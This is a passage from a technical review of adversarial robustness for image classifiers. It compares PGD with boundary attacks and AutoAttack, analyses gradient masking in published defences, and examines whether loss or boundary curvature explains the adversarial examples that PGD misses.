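| CIFAR-10, adversarial (Mądry and colleagues) | 0.03 | 57.1% | 57.1% | 57.0% |
| ImageNet (64×64), logit pairing | 0.0015 | 53.3% | 53.5% | 42.5% |
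| ImageNet, undefended ResNet-50 | 0.0006 | 51.0% | 50.2% | 37.0% |

*Distillation and logit pairing are published defences that later attacks broke.*

The boundary attack was at least slightly better on every network, but its lead varied widely. The difference was one image in a thousand on the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, at almost exactly the usual budget, and 140 images on the undefended ResNet-50.

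The ResNet-50 budget is only 0.15 on the scale of 0 to 255, so saving the image in the ordinary 8-bit format would erase the perturbation. The slope has little room to change over such a short distance, so curvature is an unlikely cause. The loss function is a more likely one. Brendel and colleagues ran PGD on cross-entropy, which compares the correct class with a mixture of all 999 wrong classes in ImageNet. Their own attack follows the margin, which involves only the highest-scoring wrong class. They didn't run PGD on the margin, so this explanation is a guess.

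The choice of budget also makes the gaps look bigger. At a budget where half the images are vulnerable, many probably have their nearest adversarial example close to the limit, where a slightly inefficient attack is most likely to miss it. On the MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues, the best known attack left 88.4% accuracy at 0.3, and the Brendel–Bethge attack left 49.1% at 0.33. If accuracy falls evenly between those two budgets, PGD's 11-point deficit corresponds to a difference in distance of about 0.008, less than 3% of the budget.

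For ℓ2 attacks on the same network, Brendel and colleagues reported a median perturbation of 3.24 for Carlini and Wagner's attack and 1.15 for their own. *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient Based L2 Adversarial Attacks* (2019) describes a first-order attack that starts from the clean image and controls the perturbation's direction and length separately. Its median was 1.59, close to the 1.4 that the Boundary Attack had reached without gradients. The threshold filters therefore can't have removed all the useful gradient information. Pixels already above a threshold still have a slope, and an attack that handles the perturbation's length better than PGD does can evidently use it.

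### How much of the gap survives

Much of the evidence against PGD comes from runs at default settings. These may be adequate for a quick check, but a serious evaluation runs the attack until it stops improving. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* used between 100 and 10,000 iterations for this reason. It argues that the choice of optimiser matters far less than using an iterative attack at all. The Brendel–Bethge comparison supports this on CIFAR-10, where Adam made no difference, and on the two ImageNet networks, where it made almost no difference. On MNIST, however, Adam alone closed 61% of the gap on the adversarially trained network and 57% on the one with certified training.

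The effect of the loss also depends on the network. A margin-based loss should help most when the network is so confident that the gradient of cross-entropy vanishes, as may well have happened on the undefended ResNeXt. Adversarial training tends to make networks less confident, and Mądry and colleagues saw no benefit from such a loss on their adversarially trained networks. Their MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks were about one point more accurate against PGD with Carlini and Wagner's loss than with cross-entropy, even though the attack took ten more steps on CIFAR-10. Changing the loss would probably have made PGD succeed in some of the McGill comparisons where it failed, but it wouldn't have shown these two networks to be less robust.

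Extra restarts are a simpler remedy than a new attack, but Finlay and colleagues didn't test how much restarts would help. Iterative FGSM always starts at the clean image, so running it again gives the same result. They also ran LogBarrier only once per image, and they note that several random starts would improve it. Croce and Hein designed a better comparison, running both FAB and PGD with 1, 10 and 100 restarts.

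The choice between scoring by a fixed budget and scoring by distance affects comparisons of attacks, and Schott and colleagues found that it can also reverse a ranking of defences. At an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3, the network of Mądry and colleagues looked more robust than one of Schott and colleagues' models, with 88% accuracy against 77%, but it looked less robust by median distance, with 0.34 against 0.44.

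*AttackBench* compares more than 100 implementations of gradient-based attacks, in over 800 configurations, on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks. Researchers introducing a new attack usually show that it beats older ones, but their settings and numbers of passes through the network differ, which can favour the new attack. When tested under the same conditions, only very few attacks outperformed the rest. The benchmark includes only gradient-based attacks, so it can't show whether label-only attacks such as the Boundary Attack find adversarial examples that a well-run PGD misses.

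For a network like the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model, tuning removes nearly all of the net difference in untargeted ℓ∞ attacks. A somewhat larger gap remains in targeted attacks, where Brendel and colleagues report 39.7% accuracy under PGD and 37.6% under their own attack at a budget of 0.06. Even in the untargeted case, where the net difference is one image, PGD could have missed more than one adversarial example that the other attack found, because the two attacks may have failed on different images.

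Attacks by other researchers give a rough idea of how many vulnerable images PGD misses. Mądry and colleagues published their networks as a challenge and claimed 47.0% accuracy under attack for their CIFAR-10 network at 8/255. By 2019 the best outside attack had lowered this to 44.7%. The network classifies 87.3% of clean images correctly, so the original PGD attack had missed at least 5% of the images now known to be vulnerable. By a similar count, PGD missed 83% on the MNIST network in ℓ2.

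## Re-testing published defences

Researchers usually test their own defences, and re-tests by others have often found adversarial examples that the original tests missed. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner re-tested nine defences from ICLR 2018. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients. Under new attacks with the original perturbation budgets, six of those seven kept an accuracy of 9% or less, and the seventh kept 55%. One of the other two defences, adversarial training as practised by Mądry and colleagues, kept 47%, and Athalye and colleagues believe it doesn't obfuscate gradients.

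Athalye and colleagues broke these defences by repairing the gradients and then running ordinary iterative attacks such as PGD, without using boundary attacks. Some defences first pass the image through a cleaning step that barely changes it but has no usable derivative. Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA) runs this step normally to get the network's output, but treats it as leaving the image unchanged when calculating the gradient. For randomised defences, they averaged the gradient over many random draws. Where a long loop of computation made gradients vanish or explode, they changed variables so that the attack didn't have to differentiate through the loop.

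### Four attacks in one package

Repairs like these require someone to study each defence. Croce and Hein wanted a standard test that needs no tuning, so they combined four attacks into AutoAttack, which counts an image as robust only if all four fail:

- Auto-PGD on the cross-entropy loss, with one run of 100 steps.
- Auto-PGD on a targeted version of the difference of logits ratio (DLR) loss, with one run for each of the nine highest-scoring wrong classes.
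- FAB, the boundary attack that starts at the clean image, aimed at the same nine classes.
- Square Attack, which makes up to 5,000 random changes to square patches of the image. It uses the model's scores but no gradients.

AutoAttack includes FAB because it minimises the size of the perturbation instead of maximising a loss, and because it had worked on some models with masked gradients. It also includes Square Attack, which can succeed even where gradients are useless. A varied set of attacks also finds adversarial examples that the best single attack in the set misses.

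Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 deterministic models from recent papers and found a lower robust accuracy than the original papers for 48 of them. The drop exceeded 10 percentage points for 13 models and 30 points for eight. For the remaining model, AutoAttack gave a robust accuracy 0.03 points higher than a PGD attack with 180 restarts, which needs much more computation. All nine randomised models also did worse than their papers had reported, seven of them by more than 10 points.

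### An ordinary model and a masked one

These drops partly reflect how weak the original tests were, so the results for the separate attacks are more informative about PGD. The table below compares the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues with a network from bilateral adversarial training, which perturbs the training labels as well as the images. The perturbation budget is 8/255 in ℓ∞.

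| Attack | Mądry and colleagues' network | Bilateral network |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87.14% | 92.82% |
| PGD, cross-entropy, step ε/4 | 44.83% | 69.10% |
| Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | 44.75% | 69.62% |
| Auto-PGD, targeted DLR | 44.28% | 29.73% |
| FAB, targeted | 44.75% | 29.10% |
| Square Attack | 53.10% | 66.77% |
| AutoAttack (the last four combined) | 44.04% | 26.93% |

*Plain PGD ran for 100 steps from each of five starting points.*

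On the first network, AutoAttack found adversarial examples for 4,310 of the 10,000 test images. Plain PGD missed at least 79 of these, or about 2%, and FAB missed 71. Targeted Auto-PGD, an improved gradient attack, missed only 24, so FAB can have succeeded on at most 24 images where Targeted Auto-PGD failed.

On the bilateral network, AutoAttack found adversarial examples for 6,589 images. Plain PGD missed at least 4,217 of them (64%), while FAB, a decision-boundary attack, missed only 217. Targeted Auto-PGD, which stays inside the ball and maximises a loss, missed only 280, so a boundary attack wasn't needed to find most of the examples that plain PGD missed. FAB still found adversarial examples for at least 63 images that targeted Auto-PGD missed, but this is a much smaller advantage than it had over plain PGD.

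The Square Attack results show that the bilateral network masks its gradients. Square Attack doesn't use gradients, so one would expect it to do worse than plain PGD, and on Mądry and colleagues' network it did, by 8 points. On the bilateral network, however, it did better than plain PGD.

Most of the other adversarially trained CIFAR-10 models resemble the first network, though cross-entropy Auto-PGD often trailed the targeted version by 2 to 4 points. FAB was the best single attack on five CIFAR-10 models, beating targeted Auto-PGD by 0.4 to 2.4 points and cross-entropy Auto-PGD by at least 7 points.

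Part of FAB's strength comes from how it chooses a wrong class. At every step, untargeted FAB compares the estimated distances to all the wrong classes, while untargeted Auto-PGD on the DLR loss pushes towards whichever wrong class currently scores highest. Croce and Hein tested both on 24 CIFAR-10 models at 8/255, and FAB was stronger on all of them. When they aimed both attacks at each of the nine wrong classes in turn, Auto-PGD was stronger on 19 models and FAB on four, with one tie. On a model trained by adversarial interpolation, targeting lowered accuracy under Auto-PGD from 49.40% to 37.54%, but under FAB only from 40.36% to 38.99%. The targeted attacks made nine runs per image instead of five, which may explain some of the improvement, but FAB got the same number of extra runs.

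### How much the loss and step size explain

Croce and Hein also ran plain PGD with different losses and fixed step sizes, keeping the number of steps and restarts the same. These are the accuracies on the bilateral network:

| Loss | Step ε/4 | Step 2ε |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 69.10% | 61.03% |
| Margin | 65.86% | 56.71% |
| DLR | 49.01% | 35.15% |

Changing the loss and the step size closes 81% of the gap between plain PGD and AutoAttack, and targeted Auto-PGD closes 93%. Both attacks use only first derivatives, so most of PGD's failure on this network is due to the cross-entropy loss and a poor step size, not to the limits of first-order information.

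However, PGD's success on the bilateral network with a step of 2ε doesn't show that the gradients there are reliable. A step that large takes a pixel from anywhere in its allowed range to one end of it, so PGD jumps between corners of the ball instead of climbing smoothly. Croce and Hein compare this to an informed random search and suspect that the defences on which it works best have distorted the loss surface. On most other models, 2ε was the worst of the three step sizes they tried.

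The CIFAR-10 defence with the oversized scores is a cleaner case. Plain PGD with cross-entropy and a step of ε/4 left 78.94% accuracy, barely below the clean accuracy of 81.30%. Switching to the margin loss, with nothing else changed, reduced accuracy to 40.28%, close to the 40.22% under AutoAttack. The same switch reduced another defence's accuracy from 85.73% to 0.54%.

On average across all the deterministic ℓ∞ models, the choice of loss mattered more than the step-size rule. The best fixed-step PGD left 54.84% accuracy with cross-entropy and 50.42% with the margin loss, while Auto-PGD left 54.00% with cross-entropy and 48.53% with DLR. A few models with heavy gradient masking strongly affect these averages. For models trained against ℓ2 attacks, the loss hardly mattered.

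Some failures do come from the gradient itself, and in those cases FAB can do worse than PGD. One defence keeps only the largest activations in each layer, which makes the network's output change abruptly. FAB found no adversarial examples for it, while targeted Auto-PGD reduced accuracy to 32.34% and Square Attack reduced it to 20.44%. With more queries and ten restarts, Square Attack reduced accuracy to 8.0% on a sample of 500 images.

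The MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues, whose threshold filters prevent PGD from getting useful gradients in ℓ2, has a milder version of the same problem in ℓ∞. With perturbations of up to 0.3, Square Attack reduced accuracy to 88.56%, targeted Auto-PGD to 90.57% and FAB to 93.69%. FAB missed about half of the images for which AutoAttack found an adversarial example.

FAB also performs poorly against randomised defences because it returns images on or just past the decision boundary, where a slight random change in the network can restore the correct label. On one randomised classifier, accuracy was 63% under FAB and 12% under cross-entropy Auto-PGD.

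### Imbalanced gradients

Vanishing cross-entropy gradients can't fully explain PGD's poor results on the bilateral network, because PGD also did badly with the margin loss. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2020) propose another cause in *Imbalanced Gradients*. The gradient of the margin combines two terms, one that raises the best wrong class's score and one that lowers the correct class's score. If the terms point in opposite directions for some pixel, PGD moves the pixel in the direction of the larger one, even if that is the wrong direction.

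In their illustration, a single input x starts at 0 and can move anywhere between −2 and 2. Near 0, moving right lowers the correct class's score steeply, while moving left raises the wrong class's score gently. The margin (the wrong class's score minus the correct class's) therefore increases to the right, so PGD moves to 2, where the label is still correct, and misses the adversarial example at −2. An attack that only tried to raise the wrong class's score would have found it.

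Imbalance and curvature can occur together. In this example, the margin falls at first as x moves left from 0 but is positive at −2, so its slope must reverse somewhere in between. The linear approximation of the margin is badly wrong, but the gradient of one of the margin's two parts still points in the right direction. So a large error in the linear approximation is not enough to make every first-order attack fail.

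Ma and colleagues tested the idea by running PGD for 20 steps on the full margin and on each of its two parts. Using only one part weakened the attack on an ordinary adversarially trained network. On four other defences, raising only the highest wrong-class score worked better than using the full margin.

The Margin Decomposition attack targets one of the two parts of the margin for its first 20 steps and the full margin for the remaining 80. It switches to the other part at each restart. The results below are for CIFAR-10 at 8/255.

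| Training method | PGD | Margin Decomposition | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary adversarial training | 45.32% | 44.70% | 44.45% |
| Adversarial interpolation | 73.05% | 45.07% | 36.46% |
| Feature scattering | 69.35% | 42.16% | 36.65% |
| Bilateral (a different network from the one above) | 61.20% | 39.39% | 36.61% |
| Sensible adversarial training | 60.61% | 39.91% | 34.19% |

Splitting the margin probably isn't the only reason Margin Decomposition outperformed PGD. PGD took fixed steps of 0.8/255, while Margin Decomposition began with steps of 2ε and gradually shortened them. On the adversarial interpolation network, Croce and Hein reduced accuracy to 46.72% using plain PGD with the DLR loss and a step of 2ε, close to the 45.07% in the table.

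Ma and colleagues' experiment with label smoothing is better evidence. Label smoothing trains a network to give some probability to every wrong class, and three of the defences in the table use it. Ma and colleagues suspect that it makes the gradients of the wrong classes' scores too small. They trained the same type of network adversarially with and without smoothing. Smoothing raised accuracy under PGD from 45.32% to 51.15%, but accuracy under Margin Decomposition fell slightly, from 44.70% to 44.54%, so the gain of about 6 points under PGD was not a real gain in robustness.

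### The strongest recent models

*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public leaderboard that now covers more than 120 models, uses AutoAttack as its standard test. *VanillaBench* (2026) still describes it as the most widely used standardised benchmark of adversarial robustness. The top CIFAR-10 entry has a robust accuracy of 73.71% at 8/255, compared with 44% for Mądry and colleagues' network.

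Xie, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks*, ran 17 attacks on the ten CIFAR-10 models that then led the leaderboard. They also introduced a new loss, the probability of the best wrong class minus the probability of the correct class. Their figures give the share of known vulnerable images that each attack missed, where an image counts as vulnerable if any of the 17 attacks succeeded:

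| Attack | Missed on nine of the models | Missed on a mixture of classifiers |
|---|---|---|
| PGD, cross-entropy | 9–13% | 28% |
| FAB | 5–7% | 11% |
| PGD, probability margin | 3–5% | 9% |

On each of these models, FAB found more adversarial examples than PGD with cross-entropy but fewer than PGD with the new loss. A researcher who used only cross-entropy PGD would still miss a noticeable share of adversarial examples on the best current defences, but would recover more of them by replacing the loss than by switching to FAB.

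Xie and colleagues also added the attacks one at a time and counted the new successes. FAB came last, after 16 attacks that maximise a loss inside the ball, and it succeeded on no new images for any of the ten models. When they paired FAB with only their own best attack, it added between 0 and 27 successes out of 10,000 images, while targeted Auto-PGD added between 5 and 50 and did better on every model. This is strong evidence that these models have few adversarial examples that only FAB can find. It is weaker evidence about boundary attacks that start from a distant misclassified image, because none of the 17 attacks does that.

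Other researchers have also found little use for FAB on recent models. *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* (2024) examines a network trained to have small gradients, and such training might be expected to mask them. It reports that adding untargeted FAB and untargeted Auto-PGD to AutoAttack raised the success rate by only 0.08%. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) leaves FAB out of its tests on the grounds that it is much less effective than the other attacks.

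Masked gradients still appear in new work. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) studies networks that read marks on ballots and often give one of two classes a probability of exactly 1. Rounding then makes their gradients zero, and a modified DLR loss overcomes the problem. According to *Auto-ART* (2026), a literature review, recent work has found incorrect gradients in defences that clean images with a diffusion model, and masking under some settings in TRADES, a popular form of adversarial training. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* reports that a network trained with a fast single-step method had 51.31% accuracy under 50 steps of PGD and 42.43% under AutoAttack. PGD therefore missed at least 24% of the vulnerable images.

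### What AutoAttack misses

AutoAttack misses some adversarial examples too. On Xie and colleagues' ten models, the 17 attacks together found between 7 and 99 more vulnerable images per 10,000 than AutoAttack did.

One reason is that AutoAttack targets only nine of ImageNet's 999 wrong classes. *MALT Powers Up Adversarial Attacks* (Melamed, Yehudai and Shamir, 2024) instead estimates the distance to the boundary for each of the 100 highest-scoring classes, much as FAB does, and then runs Auto-PGD towards the nine that seem nearest. On two ImageNet images that had survived AutoAttack, the classes that worked ranked only 18th and 52nd by score, respectively.

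Across nine CIFAR-100 and ImageNet models, this attack succeeded on every image that AutoAttack did and lowered accuracy by up to another 0.07 points. Melamed and colleagues also tried FAB with the same choice of classes on one ImageNet model, where it left 60.64% accuracy, compared with 59.84% for Auto-PGD. Boundary geometry helped to pick the target class, but maximising a loss was a better way to reach it.

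AutoAttack can miss more adversarial examples when a defence interferes with gradients. MeanSparse modifies a trained network by suppressing small deviations of its internal features from their averages. One MeanSparse model has 75.28% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack, which would put it first on the RobustBench leaderboard. Auto-PGD with BPDA, the gradient repair from 2018, lowers this to 73.10% and moves the model to second. AutoAttack, which includes FAB and Square Attack, had missed at least 11% of the images now known to be vulnerable. On CIFAR-100, the same repair lowers another MeanSparse model's accuracy from 44.78% to 42.25%. RobustBench therefore ranks each model by its accuracy under the strongest known attack on it, and treats AutoAttack and attacks designed for a particular defence as complementary.

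## Measuring curvature: does it explain the misses?

On many of the re-tested defences, a better loss or step size lets PGD find most of the adversarial examples it had missed. Strong curvature might explain some of the remaining misses. Testing this requires measuring curvature in real networks, and researchers have used that term for several different quantities.

### Curvature of the loss and curvature of the boundary

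Loss curvature comes from the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss ℓ with respect to the pixel values:

H_ij = ∂²ℓ / ∂x_i ∂x_j

For a CIFAR-10 image, this matrix is 3,072 by 3,072, and its eigenvalues are the curvatures along 3,072 perpendicular directions. A large positive eigenvalue means the slope rises quickly as the image moves in that direction, and an eigenvalue of zero means the slope stays the same close to the image.

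Calculating the whole matrix is expensive. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, instead compare the gradients at two points a distance h apart in a direction z:

Hz ≈ (∇ℓ(x + hz) − ∇ℓ(x)) / h

They avoid a very small h because the slope of a ReLU network's scores changes only in jumps, and the formula detects a jump only if the step from x to x + hz crosses it. In the earlier example, where the jump is at distance 0.8, a step of 0.5 towards it gives a curvature of 0, while a step of 1 gives 10.

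Boundary curvature depends on the difference between two scores. Let F(x) = f_c(x) − f_j(x), where c is the correct class and j a wrong one, so that the boundary between them is the set of points where F is zero. Let n be the gradient of F divided by its length. This vector is perpendicular to the boundary, and the matrix P = I − nnᵀ removes the part of any movement that lies along n. The bending of the boundary is then, up to a sign,

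S = P H_F P / ‖∇F‖

where H_F is the Hessian of F. S is called the shape operator. Its eigenvalues for directions along the boundary are the principal curvatures, each equal to one divided by a radius of curvature. A sphere of radius 2, for instance, has a curvature of 0.5 in every direction.

The two quantities can differ greatly. In the earlier smooth example, where the margin was −1 + 0.1a + 2b², the largest second derivative is 4 everywhere. The boundary curvature is only about 0.002 at the boundary point closest to the clean image, because the margin there curves almost entirely in the direction perpendicular to the boundary. The boundary curvature is 40 at (10, 0), another point on the same boundary.

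Multiplying all the scores by ten doesn't change the boundary curvature, because both H_F and ∇F grow by the same factor. It does change the loss curvature. Take a classifier with two classes and a margin m that is exactly linear, so that the boundary is perfectly flat. The Hessian of the cross-entropy loss is then

H = p(1 − p) ∇m ∇mᵀ

where p is the probability that the model gives to the wrong class. This curvature is greatest at the boundary, where p is 0.5, and nearly vanishes where the model is confident. It also lies entirely along the gradient, so it can't turn PGD off course. A high loss curvature is therefore not enough to show that gradients are misleading.

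Paiton and colleagues tested several published formulas for boundary curvature on spheres, whose curvature is known. One formula fails to divide the gradient by its length when constructing P, and its average error reached about 150,000 on a sphere with curvature 0.1. They also report errors for the formula given above, which appeared in a 2016 paper. These errors all equal 1/(nr), where n is the number of dimensions and r is the radius. That is exactly the error caused by averaging in a spurious zero eigenvalue for the direction perpendicular to the boundary. The formula is correct without that eigenvalue, and on CIFAR-10 including it would lower the average curvature by only 0.03%.

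Paiton and colleagues avoid the extra zero by expressing one coordinate of the boundary as a function of all the others. They concede that earlier studies may have computed the correct values for their own cases, though this is hard to check without full derivations.

### Curvature brings adversarial examples closer

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues prove a relation between loss curvature and robustness, assuming that the loss near an image is quadratic. Let γ be the rise in loss needed to change the label, g the gradient at the image, ν the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian and u the direction that belongs to it. The smallest successful ℓ2 perturbation r\* then satisfies

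(‖g‖/ν) · (√(1 + 2νγ/‖g‖²) − 1) ≤ ‖r\*‖ ≤ (|g·u|/ν) · (√(1 + 2νγ/(g·u)²) − 1)

Both bounds shrink as ν grows. For example, if ‖g‖ = 1, γ = 1 and g·u = 0.5, the nearest adversarial example is between 1 and 2 away without curvature, and between 0.36 and 0.40 away when ν = 10.

The theorem bounds the distance to the nearest adversarial example but doesn't establish whether PGD can find it. For the margin in the smooth example, that distance is between 0.68 and 0.71, although the gradient at the clean image suggests 10. The bounds are correct, and PGD still reaches that region easily from a random start.

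To see how training affects curvature, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues fine-tuned ordinary networks on adversarial examples made with DeepFool. They used CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers, and averaged the eigenvalues over 100 test images. Before fine-tuning, a few eigenvalues were very large and the rest small. After fine-tuning, the large ones had dropped sharply. The CIFAR-10 networks had these accuracies at an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255:

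| Attack | Original network | After adversarial fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM (one step) | 38.0% | 61.0% |
| DeepFool, ℓ∞ version | 11.0% | 57.5% |
| PGD, 7 steps | 0.5% | 57.2% |
| PGD, 20 steps | 0.2% | 56.9% |

On the original, highly curved network, 20-step PGD missed adversarial examples for at most 0.2% of the test images. Curvature made FGSM's single step much less effective, but PGD recalculates the gradient at each step, and seven steps were enough to fool the network on almost every image. Here, curvature mainly meant that the attack needed a few more steps.

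This is strong evidence that a curved loss doesn't generally make PGD fail, but it comes from an easy case. An ordinary network usually has adversarial examples well inside the budget, where PGD seldom misses them. The same curvature might matter more on an image whose nearest adversarial example is barely inside the budget.

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues also measured how closely the gradient lines up with the most curved direction. On a scale from 0 (perpendicular) to 1 (parallel), the alignment averaged 0.43 over 1,000 images before fine-tuning and 0.90 afterwards. Two random directions would score about 0.02. In the smooth trap described earlier, the alignment is exactly 0. Real networks are far from this on a typical image, but an average can't rule it out for a small number of images, and those might be the ones PGD misses.

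To test whether low curvature itself makes a network robust, the researchers trained networks with a penalty on changes in the gradient near each image. The penalty raised a large CIFAR-10 network's accuracy under 20-step PGD at 8/255 from 0.0% to 41.4%, compared with 45.8% for adversarial training. They then attacked the penalized network with SPSA, which estimates gradients from the scores of randomly perturbed images. The network's accuracy was 44.5% under SPSA and 41.1% under 100-step PGD. The two attacks reached similar margins on all but a few of 1,000 sampled images.

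Testing the curvature explanation requires this kind of image-by-image comparison, but the researchers ran it only on a network trained to have low curvature. If the explanation is right, the two attacks should disagree more on a highly curved network. The comparison also used SPSA, which isn't a boundary attack.

### How the boundary bends near real images

Paiton and colleagues mapped the boundary around 100 CIFAR-10 test images, ten from each class. For each image they searched for the nearest point on the boundary, then repeated the search in directions perpendicular to all the earlier ones until they had 50 directions. They also drew random mixtures of these directions and used a binary search to find where each one crossed the boundary.

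Paiton and colleagues found that the distance to the boundary grew slowly and smoothly as they added directions. They conclude that adversarial examples are neither isolated points nor the tips of sharp protrusions in the boundary. If the wrong-label region is this broad, an attack doesn't have to find a very small region. But their search used a gradient-based optimiser, so it could have missed isolated regions for the same reasons as PGD.

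They measured curvature for 50 of the images, in ten directions each. The boundary was more curved between an image and its adversarial examples than between two ordinary test images. It was also more curved along the adversarial directions than along random ones, so sampling directions at random will underestimate the curvature an attack encounters. They found curvature of both signs at every boundary point. In ordinary networks, the boundary near the images tended to bend away from them, and the closest-point condition described earlier doesn't limit curvature of that sign.

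Adversarial training moved the boundary farther away and made it flatter. The training method affected curvature much more than the network's architecture did. A check on a larger type of network gave similar results, but used only ten images.

We can learn little about PGD's misses from these measurements. Paiton and colleagues didn't compare attacks, so they didn't separate images on which PGD fails from images on which it succeeds. They also replaced ReLU with ELU, a similar function whose slope changes continuously, so that they could calculate second derivatives. As a result, their measurements don't capture jumps in the gradient.

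Sun (2025), in *Curvature Dynamic Black-box Attack*, estimates boundary curvature from the model's predicted labels alone. The method runs a variant of CGBA and fits a circle to the boundary between two successive points of the attack. On both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, ordinary networks had more curved boundaries than networks trained to resist adversarial examples. But the main CIFAR-10 measurements used ℓ2 distances between 1 and 6, at least twice the usual budget of 0.5. The estimates also depend on how many queries the attack uses to find its direction.

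Sun warns against using curvature to predict whether an attack will succeed. Targeted attacks encounter more curved boundaries than untargeted ones and progress more slowly, so in that comparison higher curvature goes with a harder attack. But ordinary networks also have more curved boundaries than robust ones, and they are easier to fool.

### Curvature along the path of an attack

A measurement at the clean image can miss curvature farther along the attack's path. *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* measured curvature as the size of the Hessian divided by the size of the gradient in two ImageNet networks, one trained with a penalty on large gradients and the other trained adversarially. At the clean images, the averages were almost the same, 2.15 and 2.17. A short way from those images towards the adversarial examples found by five-step PGD, curvature rose much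 more in the network trained with the gradient penalty.

PGD also missed at least 9% of the known vulnerable images on that network. Accuracy was 54% under a 100-step PGD attack and 51.58% under AutoAttack. The combined AutoAttack score doesn't show whether a boundary attack or a version of PGD with a better loss found the missed images.

Results for two smaller CIFAR-10 networks in the same study don't fit the curvature explanation well. With 50 steps and five restarts, PGD missed at least 18% of the known vulnerable images on the network trained with a gradient penalty and at least 24% on the adversarially trained one. If rising curvature were the main cause of the misses, we would expect the opposite order. This comparison is indirect because the study measured curvature along the attack path only in the ImageNet networks.

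Walter, Adilova and colleagues (2025), in *When Flatness Does (Not) Guarantee Adversarial Robustness*, study a different kind of flatness: how little the loss changes when the network's weights change. They measure its opposite, sharpness, in the layer that turns the network's internal features into class scores:

κ = ‖w‖² · Σ_j p_j(1 − p_j) · Σ_i φ_i²

Here w denotes the layer's weights, p_j the probability of class j, and φ_i the value of feature i. Low sharpness provably limits how much the loss can rise within a small distance of the image, but an adversarial example may still exist farther away.

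The term p_j(1 − p_j) is small whenever the model is confident, whether or not it is right. Walter and colleagues tracked sharpness during a ten-step PGD attack on a CIFAR-10 network. It peaked at the decision boundary, then fell almost to zero as the network became confident in a wrong label. PGD crossed the peak without difficulty. Cross-entropy produces such a peak even for the linear classifier above, so a peak doesn't require a curved boundary.

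They also multiplied the last layer's weights by factors of up to 50, the same change that makes gradients vanish in the defence with the oversized scores. At high factors, the loss stayed almost constant over much of the attack path and then rose sharply. A flat loss around an image can therefore be a warning sign that PGD has no slope to follow.

Smooth progress by PGD isn't a reliable sign of robustness either. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (Durgule, 2026) compares two small networks trained on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures, using adversarial examples with budgets of 0.1 and 0.2. Their average loss curves during 20-step PGD looked nearly the same, but their accuracies at a budget of 0.2 were 8.35% and 68.24%, respectively.

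That contrast is weaker than it looks. Durgule recorded the loss curves at a budget of 0.1, where the two accuracies were 72.98% and 75.26%. Similar curves therefore went with similar robustness at that budget, but they did not predict robustness at a larger one.

Durgule's measurements of gradient direction are more relevant to curvature. At the start of the attack, the similarity between successive gradients averaged 0.76 in the first network and 0.20 in the second, where 1 means the same direction and 0 perpendicular. The gradient turned far more in the second network, although the two were almost equally robust at that budget. We can't tell whether the turning made PGD miss any adversarial examples without a stronger attack for comparison.

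Angelakis and Gomez-Barrero (2026), in *Curvature Under Attack in hZACH-ViT*, use "curvature" in another sense. Their networks compare features in a curved space whose curvature is set by the designer. On medical scans of organs, lowering the setting from 1 to 0.1 raised the success rate of a strong PGD-based attack from 89.7% to 99.3%. At the higher setting, the attack also took longer, less direct paths through the feature space.

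But at the higher setting, 44% of the clean images' features hit a numerical limit, while none did at the lower one. Near the limit, the network barely responded to changes in the length of the feature vector, so Angelakis and Gomez-Barrero don't claim that the curved space itself makes the network robust. They also can't attribute the whole difference to the limit, because they trained the two versions separately.

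### The missing measurement

None of the studies reviewed here measured curvature specifically at the images where PGD failed and a boundary attack succeeded, so the link between curvature and those misses is inferred from theory and from comparisons of whole networks. The ω that Finlay and Oberman estimated is a worst case over all images, so it can't show whether curvature is unusual at the missed images.

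The results across networks give little support to the inference that curvature explains PGD's misses. If it did, PGD should miss the most adversarial examples on ordinary networks, which have the most curved losses and boundaries. But PGD fooled Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues' ordinary network on nearly every image, and two of its worst results came from networks trained to be robust, the public MNIST network (under ℓ2 attacks) and the bilateral network. The undefended ResNeXt in the McGill experiments is an exception, but vanishing gradients may well explain PGD's failures there.

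The defence with the oversized scores is also evidence against boundary curvature as a general explanation, because PGD needed only a different loss there. Gradient jumps, imbalanced gradients, and steps that overshoot and bounce off the edge of the budget can also cause misses. These causes partly overlap with curvature. For example, a gradient jump looks like strong curvature when the measurement spans it.

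A direct test would start with images for which a boundary attack has found an adversarial example within the budget. Researchers would run a well-tuned PGD on these images, with a margin-based loss, shrinking steps and many restarts, and then compare the curvature around the images where it fails with the curvature around those where it succeeds. They would have to match the two groups by distance to the nearest known adversarial example, because PGD fails more often when that distance is close to the budget. If curvature were no higher around the missed images than around their matches, it would be an unlikely cause of the misses.

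Curvature measurements would have to cover both PGD's path and the line from the clean image to the adversarial example PGD missed. Second derivatives at the clean image alone wouldn't be enough, because they don't capture gradient jumps farther out.

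## Training experiments: do first-order defences hold against other attacks?

Researchers use first-order attacks such as PGD both to train models to be robust and to measure how robust they are. Some also treat resistance to these attacks as close to a guarantee of robustness, based on the conjecture that no other attack limited to gradients does much better. One of these uses can be sound when another isn't. Training on PGD might make a model more robust even if testing with PGD overstates the improvement, and a model that no known attack can fool might still have adversarial examples.

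### Single-step training and catastrophic overfitting

FGSM takes only one step, so training on it costs much less than training on PGD. Training usually goes well at first. Then, often within one epoch (a pass through the training data), the model's accuracy under PGD falls to almost nothing, while its accuracy under FGSM stays high or even rises. Researchers call this catastrophic overfitting. Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026), in *SORA*, measured it on a ResNet-18 network for CIFAR-10 with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255:

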